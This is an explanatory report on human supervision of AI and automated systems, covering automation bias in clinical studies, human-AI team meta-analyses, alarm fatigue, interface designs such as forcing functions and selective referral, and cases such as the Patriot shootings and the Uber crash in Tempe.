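In a third experiment, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn knee ligament in the MRI scans of 200 patients. Each clinician read all the scans twice, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without, in random order and two weeks apart. Wang and colleagues published a breakdown of all 8,000 assisted readings, which can be used to calculate how often the clinicians caught the AI system's errors.

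| Experiment | Who checked | AI errors caught | Correct on the same cases without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: wrong score suggested | Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | Not measured |
| Dratsch and colleagues: wrong score suggested | Moderately experienced radiologists | 25% | Not measured |
| Dratsch and colleagues: wrong score suggested | Very experienced radiologists | 46% | Not measured |
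| Eye-tracking study: cancer left unmarked | Ten screening readers | 39% | 71% |
| Wang and colleagues: wrong diagnosis | Forty clinicians | 67% | 77% |

In the two experiments that made the comparison, clinicians did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they had its advice than when they worked alone. Radiologists in the Dratsch study scored about 80% when the AI's suggestion was right, regardless of experience, so experience mattered mostly when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez points out that wrong suggestions were far more common than in clinical use and that no patient depended on the answers, so the figures show that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it would at work.

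The knee experiment also shows why a hospital might want the AI anyway. With the AI, clinicians went from a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 833 readings, and from a right one to a wrong one in 132. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, compared with about 91% for the AI alone. They overruled fewer than 1% of its correct diagnoses. Still, in nearly half of the 290 readings they got wrong with the AI, they had been right without it. The 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards all denied that the AI had misled them.

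People trained in AI still seem to be misled by its errors. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in AI worked through six written cases with a language model's suggestions. For half of the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained serious errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these errors lowered diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points. The trial had no untrained group, so training may have helped somewhat.

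*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, found a milder effect: clear automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases, while the AI improved performance overall. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though it may have made the resulting errors larger. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

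### When a person and an AI system beat either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, combining 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scales, the analysis expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

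On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from a single set of experiments illustrate the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time on both.

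| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. For example, someone who knows birds will notice when an AI badly misidentifies one. Most people can hardly tell a fake hotel review from a real one, so they are often wrong when they overrule the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied, as in most schemes of human supervision.

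Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, this time only those involving generative AI. The October 2026 results cover 420 papers. People with AI still did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 measurements allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That finding is exploratory, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

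The better an AI system is compared with its human supervisor, the more likely the supervisor is to make results worse on average. This is a problem for anyone who wants to add a supervisor because the system has become very good. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians diagnosing written cases had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The knee experiment is an exception. The AI was slightly more accurate than the average clinician, yet the two together outperformed either alone, probably because they made different mistakes. Working alone, the clinicians correctly diagnosed about 77% of the cases that the AI got wrong. A supervisor who is less accurate than the AI can still be useful if she makes different mistakes, which is consistent with the Swiss cheese model.

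Average accuracy also treats every mistake as equally bad. If a nurse wrongly overrules the referral system for 50 patients with sore knees and correctly overrules it for 5 patients with cancer, she lowers overall accuracy but still prevents a good deal of harm. A hospital can't use either meta-analysis to determine whether supervision would pass the Hand test, because the test depends on the harm from each kind of error.

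### Professionals overseeing a biased system

In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether supervisors who know exactly what is wrong with an AI system correct for it, in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to.

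A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI they no longer did, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. Italian applicants also lost out under the generic AI.

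Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The AI's bias still affected the professionals' decisions, even though they ignored much of its good advice.

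Participants' pay depended on how well the applicant they chose did sums or how much money a borrower returned, and nobody penalised discrimination. With other incentives they might have resisted the generic AI more. But real employers also reward results, and in follow-up interviews participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule a recommendation. An explicit warning made little difference, which is discouraging for the EU's AI Act because it relies partly on making supervisors aware of a system's limits.

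### Why the Swedish screening trial went well

The most favourable evidence comes from MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, the system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

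*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, either because the last screening missed it or because it was not yet visible then.

| | With AI | Standard reading by two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
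| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial met its main aim, which was to show that AI support was not appreciably worse. The radiologists also had 44% fewer scans to read. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

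Radiologists did well with AI in Sweden's MASAI trial but badly in the Dratsch experiment, partly because the studies measured different things. MASAI counted all cancers, whereas Dratsch and colleagues looked at what happened when the AI's advice was wrong. Suppose that an AI system marks 85 of 100 cancers. Without it, radiologists find 74 of the 100, including 11 of the 15 that the AI would miss. With it, they find 75 of the 85 marked cancers but only 6 of the other 15, for a total of 81. They find more cancers overall, even though they miss more of the ones that the AI misses.

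The radiologists also had a different job. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, they were shown the AI's conclusion. In MASAI, the AI mainly determined how much attention each scan should get and marked where to look. A radiologist could check a marked spot by looking at it. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when people can check its output this easily, although no trial has tested this directly. MASAI also divided the work between people and AI, the arrangement that did better in Vaccaro and colleagues' update.

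Sorting the scans may also have weakened the low-prevalence effect. In a Norwegian study of the AI version used in MASAI, 87% of the cancers found at screening had the top score. If a tenth of all scans get that score, cancer turns up in roughly one in 18 of the scans that two radiologists read, compared with one in 156 overall. The drawback is that cancer turns up in about one in 1,100 of the remaining scans, and only one radiologist reads them.

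MASAI offers more support for having a nurse read every letter, and a second nurse read the tenth that the referral system ranks riskiest, than for having nurses approve the system's classifications one by one. It doesn't show that a hospital can safely rely on one-by-one approval. The two-nurse scheme would take more staff time than the hospital's current one. MASAI saved time only because Swedish radiologists were already reading every scan twice.

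### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had misidentified as missiles. On 23 March, a battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The UK Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the Tornado's loss in 2004. The Patriot system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so the Patriot crew believed they were the target and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their battery lacked the communications equipment to connect to the wider air-defence network, and the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The inquiry also noted that the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they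 had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

The crew had the authority to refuse, but they had no independent source against which to check the computer's wrong classification. The nurse whose letter leaves out the decisive symptom is in a similar position, except that she can phone the family doctor.

The rarity of enemy missiles in Iraq in 2003 also made the crews' job harder. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, compared about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft with nine missiles that Patriot batteries had engaged, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. If the system had mistaken one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about as many false alarms as real ones. The task force found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that their operators had learned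 to trust the software. That may suit a heavy missile attack, when hesitation is deadly, but almost everything in the sky over Iraq was friendly.

### Do supervision rules protect people or excuse bad systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people cannot reliably do what most of these policies expect of them. The policies may then do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, instead of having to show that the algorithm is good enough to use.

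Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, an approach he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that the planned supervision works. The public or its representatives would then review the decision.

The Epic Sepsis Model is software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez recounts that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had been supervising it throughout, but each saw one alert at a time and could not see the overall pattern.

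The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, shares many of these doubts but still wants people involved. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), it argues that human judgement is essential in situations the designers did not foresee, such as a self-driving car on a road with missing markings. A nurse may likewise be the only one to notice that a letter about one patient has ended up in another patient's file. The EDPS adds that the person needs enough time to react and an interface that helps them intervene.

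Another reply to Green is that human supervisors do more than catch errors. A patient who thinks the system got her case wrong needs someone who can listen to new information and change the decision. Somebody also has to be able to shut the system down. Neither task requires a person to stay alert through thousands of correct decisions, so the evidence on vigilance is a much weaker argument against giving these tasks to people.

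Human supervision brings these benefits only if supervisors have the authority to change how the system is used. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, and about 40% of the results were lower than teachers had predicted. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes that an external advisory group existed but had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm. The government abandoned the grades within days, after students protested in the streets.

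The hospital would struggle to meet Green's burden of proof. If the nurses' true catch rate is 60%, the hospital would need to observe about 92 errors to measure it to within 10 percentage points. About 92,000 letters would normally contain that many errors, and someone would have to reread every letter to find the errors the nurses missed. The hospital could instead plant 92 misclassified letters among a week's 20,000, but errors would then be more than five times as common as usual, and the nurses would probably catch a larger share than in an ordinary week.

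## Which interface designs reduce supervisors' errors?

The best-supported designs make a particular mistake hard to commit or let supervisors quickly check the machine's answer against something else. Giving supervisors more information about an AI system's reasoning has a weaker record, and often makes them more likely to accept whatever the system recommends. The strongest evidence comes from cockpits and hospital wards, and mostly concerns machines much simpler than today's AI systems.

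### Look-alike controls in wartime aircraft

During the Second World War, American pilots of certain aircraft often retracted the wheels just after landing, when they meant to retract the wing flaps. Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist at Wright Field, investigated in 1943. According to *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997), he immediately noticed that the P-47, B-17 and B-25 had their wheel and flap controls side by side, in most cases as identical switches or nearly identical levers. In the C-47 transport plane, the two controls were apart and worked differently, and copilots never made the mistake.

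The pilots were well trained and the aircraft worked as designed, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today’s Planes Safer* (2022), so more training or better engines would not have solved the problem. Chapanis put a small rubber-tyred wheel on the end of the wheel control and a wedge on the end of the flap control so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. According to Roscoe, crews of the modified aircraft stopped confusing the two, and the shapes became standard worldwide after the war. He wrote largely from memory and letters, and gives no accident counts.

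After the war, military psychologists asked pilots to describe a mistake in detail, then looked for other designs that had misled many of them. Paul Fitts and Richard Jones analysed 460 errors in using controls, and a second report, the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), analysed 270 errors in reading instruments. The hospital could study the errors its nurses miss in the same way. If most of the missed letters have the decisive sentence on the second page, the hospital should change the screen before it retrains the nurses.

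Chapanis later worked on telephone operators' keypads, which had two rows of five digits. Operators keyed a wrong number in 13% of calls, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Alphonse Chapanis*. He tested six layouts and found that three rows of three, with the zero off to the side, worked better.

On a nurse's screen, the equivalent of the wartime levers might be two grey buttons, "urgent" and "non-urgent", a finger's width apart. If nurses hit the wrong one once in every 2,000 letters, they would add about 500 misfiled referrals a year to the 1,000 that the AI system produces. Moving the buttons apart and giving them different shapes costs almost nothing and only has to be done once.

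### Bar-code checks and workarounds

A forcing function makes an unsafe action impossible, or delays it until someone has done a check. For example, a microwave oven won't run with its door open. In many hospitals, a nurse must scan the bar codes on a patient's wristband and on a medicine's packet before giving the medicine. A computer compares both with the doctor's order and warns the nurse if they don't match.

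In *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, Poon and colleagues (2010) studied an academic medical centre while it was introducing a bar-code system. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses on wards with and without bar codes. Two clinicians then judged which errors could have harmed the patient.

| | Without bar codes | With bar codes |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in giving medicines, apart from timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
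| Potentially harmful errors, apart from timing | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Errors in transcribing doctors' orders | 6.1% | 0% |

The system prevented about 15 potentially harmful errors per 1,000 doses. It reduced the number of doses given early or late by 27%, but potentially harmful timing errors did not change significantly. Transcription errors disappeared because orders reached the nurse electronically and nobody had to copy them out. Removing a step where people make mistakes worked better than checking one. The study compared wards before and after the change, so other improvements at the hospital may have contributed.

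Later research has found similar but less consistent results. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* describes four systematic reviews, which suggest that bar codes may reduce errors such as giving the wrong drug or dose, or giving a drug to the wrong patient, but do little to reduce timing errors. Results vary considerably between studies, perhaps because hospitals use the systems differently.

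Some staff get around the bar-code check. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* cites earlier research that found 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes. For instance, staff attached copies of patients' bar codes to computer carts, or scanned several patients' medicines in advance and carried them on a cart. Scanning a code on a cart confirms that the medicine matches an order, but not that the right patient is in the bed. The computer still records a completed check, so managers looking at the records may think the ward is safer than it is.

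Bar codes let machines monitor people, reversing the usual arrangement. Roscoe writes that this idea once seemed radical and that it is based on the observation that people are forgetful and poor at keeping watch. Cameras that check whether a driver is looking at the road apply the same idea.

How much a forcing function helps depends on the check it requires. A nurse can't close a case on the hospital's screen until she has opened the letter, but she can open it without reading it. The hospital could instead make her select the sentence that best supports the classification. If that took ten seconds per case, it would add about 2,800 hours a year, or a sixth of the time the nurses now spend reading. A tired nurse could still select a sentence at random, but a manager could spot this by looking at a few of her choices.

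### Why pilots heed alarms that doctors override

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into a mountain because they don't realise where they are, an accident known as controlled flight into terrain. Since 1974, US airlines have had to fit equipment that warns crews when they are too close to the ground. The early version detected only terrain directly below, so if the ground ahead rose steeply, the warning could come too late for the crew to climb. The newer version compares the aircraft's position with a digital terrain map and warns the crew well in advance.

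In December 1995, an American Airlines jet hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. US regulators then studied a newer terrain warning system, TAWS, and required it on most turbine-powered passenger aeroplanes by March 2005. Potter's (2006) Federal Aviation Administration report, *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, found that no US-registered aeroplane with TAWS had ever had such an accident. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, the generation of jets that introduced TAWS had an 87% lower rate of fatal terrain crashes than the generation before. Those jets also had better navigation and displays, so the warnings don't account for the whole reduction.

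These crashes still happen. *Controlled Flight Into Terrain*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, counts 25 between 2012 and 2021, with 323 deaths. IATA (2026) reports another in 2025, which killed 48 people on a turboprop in the former Soviet Union. An earlier study of nine such accidents, IATA's *CFIT* (2016), found that in some, the equipment gave the crew enough time, but they reacted late or did not climb hard enough.

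Hospital alarms have a much worse record. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that intensive care nurses must respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and that studies have found 86% to 99.5% of monitor alarms to be false. If a patient's monitor sounded 300 times a day and 90% of the alarms were false, a nurse who spent one minute on each alarm would lose four and a half hours a day to false ones.

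Doctors also override many software warnings about medicines. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. The rate is no lower for the alerts that software ranks as most serious. At one teaching hospital, doctors overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" drug interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*.

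But an override is often the right decision. When pharmacists at that hospital reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Doctors may also act on an alert that they formally override. Doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of interaction alerts, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023). The most common reasons these doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%), as the alert recommended. Some may have chosen a reason just to close the window.

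People can get used to dismissing alarms. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss the true ones. Clinicians learn from each false alarm that ignoring it does no harm, and a true alarm looks exactly the same. In laboratory work by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If one alarm in ten is real and a nurse answers one in ten without being able to tell which are real, she misses nine out of ten real emergencies. Some staff also switch alarms off. *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* cites a survey of more than 1,300 hospital workers in which 78% agreed that nuisance alarms reduce trust and lead clinicians to disable alarms inappropriately.

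Better targeting of alerts seems to help. At the teaching hospital, one combination of two kinds of blood thinner caused half of the severe alerts. The software also looked for interactions over too long a period and ignored patients' own test results. Primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals had screened out unimportant alerts, and *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that doctors there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. Reviewers judged about a third of a sample of the overrides inappropriate, but the sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so it doesn't represent all overrides.

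Terrain warnings have several advantages over drug alerts. They are rare, they concern an immediate danger to the crew, and they call for one action that pilots have practised. Designers can't give every alarm these qualities, but they can choose how readily it sounds. Suppose the hospital adds an alarm for suspicious classifications. At a strict setting it flags 5,000 letters a year, including 500 of the 1,000 errors, so one flag in ten is right. At a looser setting it flags 50,000, including 700 errors. The extra 45,000 flags find only 200 more errors, or one for every 225 flags. If nurses stop taking the alarm seriously as a result, they may miss more errors than the extra flags find. Prompts that ask people to approve an AI agent's actions have the same problem.

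### Explanations help when they make checking cheaper

Showing supervisors why an AI system reached its answer may not help them notice its mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested such explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Participants who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

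An explanation can sound just as convincing when the answer is wrong. If the referral system adds "no alarming symptoms; pain followed exercise" to its classification, the nurse has a plausible reason to agree but still doesn't know whether the letter mentions weight loss. Longer explanations may make this worse. Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues warn in *The European commitment to human-centered technology* that large amounts of information can persuade users to approve a result without verifying it.

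Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that explanations do help in some conditions. Their 731 participants solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, explanations made little difference because people could check the answer themselves. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when an explanation made the answer easier to check. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money.

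On this account, people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against what they expect to gain from checking, and accept the answer when the effort isn't worth it. The two experiments are then compatible, because an explanation of a logic question takes about as much work to verify as the question takes to answer, whereas it is easy to see whether a line drawn through a maze crosses a wall.

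Newer experiments with language models fit this pattern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources let readers check an answer against something other than the model's own explanation.

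For the hospital, this is a reason to highlight passages in the original letter rather than summarise the system's reasons. A nurse can check a highlighted sentence in seconds, but highlights also make omission errors more likely. One remedy is to have a separate program, with no access to the AI system's decision, highlight every sentence about symptoms, whichever classification it supports.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

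Cognitive forcing designs make people think about a case before they can accept a machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried three versions on 199 people choosing ingredients to make meals healthier. In the first, participants made a choice before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then revise it. In the second, they had to wait for the recommendation, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked.

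Participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so a hospital might see the least improvement among the staff who most need it.

Having supervisors make their own decision before they see an AI's advice may make them more stubborn without making them more discerning. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. A design with this effect leads supervisors to catch more of the AI's errors but also to reject more of its correct outputs.

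Users' dislike matters because they or their managers can often change the settings. A half-minute delay on a million letters would take about 8,300 hours a year, half the time needed to read them at a minute each. The hospital would have good reason to switch the delay off, or to keep it only for letters that mention a symptom associated with cancer.

### Showing doubt and referring doubtful cases

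An AI system could also show the supervisor how likely each answer is to be wrong, so that she can focus on the answers that most need checking. This works only if the system gives wrong answers a higher estimated chance of error than right ones, and if she interprets the estimates correctly.

The wording of a language model's answer works as a display, even if nobody designed it as one, because it affects how reliable users think the answer is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people models' answers to test questions and asked how likely each was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling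 right answers from wrong ones.

If an AI system refers only its doubtful cases to a person, designers must decide whether to show that person the system's prediction. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked people to identify whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained animals. People did better on the referred photographs when they knew the system had referred them but didn't see its prediction. This makes sense, since a system's predictions are least reliable on the cases it refers.

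The possible savings and risks are both large. Suppose, using invented figures, that the hospital's system refers the 2% of letters for which its confidence is lowest to nurses, who have more time for each one and catch 90% of the errors among them.

| | Letters nurses read | Errors in those letters | Errors caught | Uncaught errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses read every letter | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
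| Referral, with well-placed doubt | 20,000 | 700 | 630 | 370 |
| Referral, with poorly placed doubt | 20,000 | 300 | 270 | 730 |

If the system's doubt is well placed, slightly fewer errors go uncaught and the nurses do a fiftieth of the reading. About one referred letter in 29 contains an error, instead of one in 1,000, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. If the doubt is poorly placed, nearly twice as many errors get through, and the nurses never see most of them. The hospital can tell which is happening only by having someone regularly reread a random sample of the letters the system did not refer.

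Referral also changes the nurse's job. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records a workshop at which Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, described a call centre that automated its easy calls. The staff then had one difficult call after another, and became more stressed and anxious without the breaks that easy calls had given them. A nurse who reads only ambiguous letters would need more time for each one, and probably other work in between.

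### How to test an interface

Designers are poor judges of their own screens because they already know where everything is. The usual remedy is a usability test, in which people like the eventual users do realistic tasks while observers record what goes wrong. Medical-device makers have long experience with these tests. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that makers first list the tasks where a user's mistake could cause serious harm. It then advises them to test the final design under realistic conditions, with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, and to ask participants why they made each mistake.

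Fifteen people are enough to reveal common problems. If a confusing button causes one user in ten to make a mistake, the chance that at least one of the 15 makes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. For a problem that affects one user in a hundred, it is only 14%. The FDA's approach aims to find and remove the causes of mistakes, not to estimate how often they happen, but testing how well people supervise an AI system requires both.

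To measure the catch rate, testers have to plant errors. These should be mistakes the system really makes, including some where the letter doesn't mention the decisive symptom. Testers also need to include plenty of correctly classified letters, because otherwise a nurse who objects to everything would appear to supervise well.

Suppose the hospital compares its current screen with a new one. It needs about 80 planted errors on each screen to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80%. It needs about 4,700 correctly classified letters on each to have the same chance of detecting a fall in the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.5%. At a minute per letter, the test takes about 160 hours, or four nurses for a week. The calculation treats every letter as independent, so a test with only four nurses would need more letters to allow for differences between the nurses.

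People in such a test meet more errors than usual, and they know that someone is watching. Tara Behrend of Michigan State University told the National Academies' workshop about surgical trainees who performed unnaturally because they feared that an AI training system would record their mistakes. Comparing two screens is more reliable than looking at either catch rate alone, because the test conditions affect both. The hospital should repeat the test after several months, when the new screen has become routine, to find out whether an improvement lasts.

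Before the EU's AI Act was final, Calero Valdez and colleagues argued that it needed robust methods for assessing how AI systems affect their users. Such tests would also provide a measurable target for the Act's duty to make supervisors aware of automation bias. For example, a maker could show that nurses catch more planted errors with its screen, which is better evidence than a warning in the manual.

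### Where design cannot help

No display helps a supervisor who has no time to act. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told the National Academies' workshop about a case where people could oversee autonomous vehicles but could not intervene to prevent a crash. Some US fighter jets deal with this problem by having the computer take control if the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't respond to a warning. The computer steers away and then hands control back. This can save a pilot who makes a mistake or loses consciousness, but it doesn't protect against the computer's own mistakes.

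An interface also can't show information that nobody has collected. If the family doctor left out the patient's weight loss, the screen could show recent weights from another record, which might help a great deal by giving the nurse an independent source. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no link to the wider air-defence network, which might have provided such a source. A clearer display of the same wrong classification would only have made the crew more confident in it.

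The hardest case is an AI system that is much better than its supervisor. Suppose a nurse working alone would misfile 2% of letters and the system 0.1%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If she classified all million letters without seeing the system's answers, she would disagree with it about 21,000 times and be right in about 980 of those cases, or one in 21. A screen that encouraged her to trust her own judgement would make the results far worse. The hospital could instead have a doctor check every letter on which she and the system disagreed. At five minutes each, that would take about 1,750 hours a year and could catch nearly all of the system's errors.

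That arrangement depends on two assumptions that may fail. The doctor must be able to tell who is right, which may be impossible when the AI system works on problems beyond any available expert. The nurse must also keep reading carefully even though the system is nearly always right. Hiding the system's answer until she has decided would stop her from copying it, but she could still classify every letter as non-urgent and rarely be wrong.

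## What happened when all three precautions were applied to driver assistance?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. No outside body had approved the tests. The one person supervising the car was streaming a television show on her phone, and the car gave her no warning until a fifth of a second before the impact.

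Eight years later, a Tesla driver-assistance system reached European roads with all three precautions in place. A public authority had tested it for 18 months, the driver had to supervise it, and the car monitored the driver's attention. It is too early to say whether this combination prevents deaths, but the two cases show how much each precaution depends on the others.

### The Tempe crash

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's own data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision.

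| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software reclassified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
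| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly ahead, recognised an emergency and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | It planned a gentle slowdown and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

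Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her. If the software then calculated that the maximum permitted braking could not prevent a crash, the car did not brake hard to soften the impact. It was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

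The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during automated driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for giving one command priority over another if they conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

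The operator had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up with one second left. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and prevent the collision.

The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. She also broke a company rule by using her phone, so complacency doesn't explain everything. But Uber had reason to expect this, because it had caught 18 operators breaking the same rule in the previous year, even though it rarely reviewed the video from the cameras in its cars.

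Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat beside the driver to record unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and gave both jobs to one person. It used the better interface to cut human supervision.

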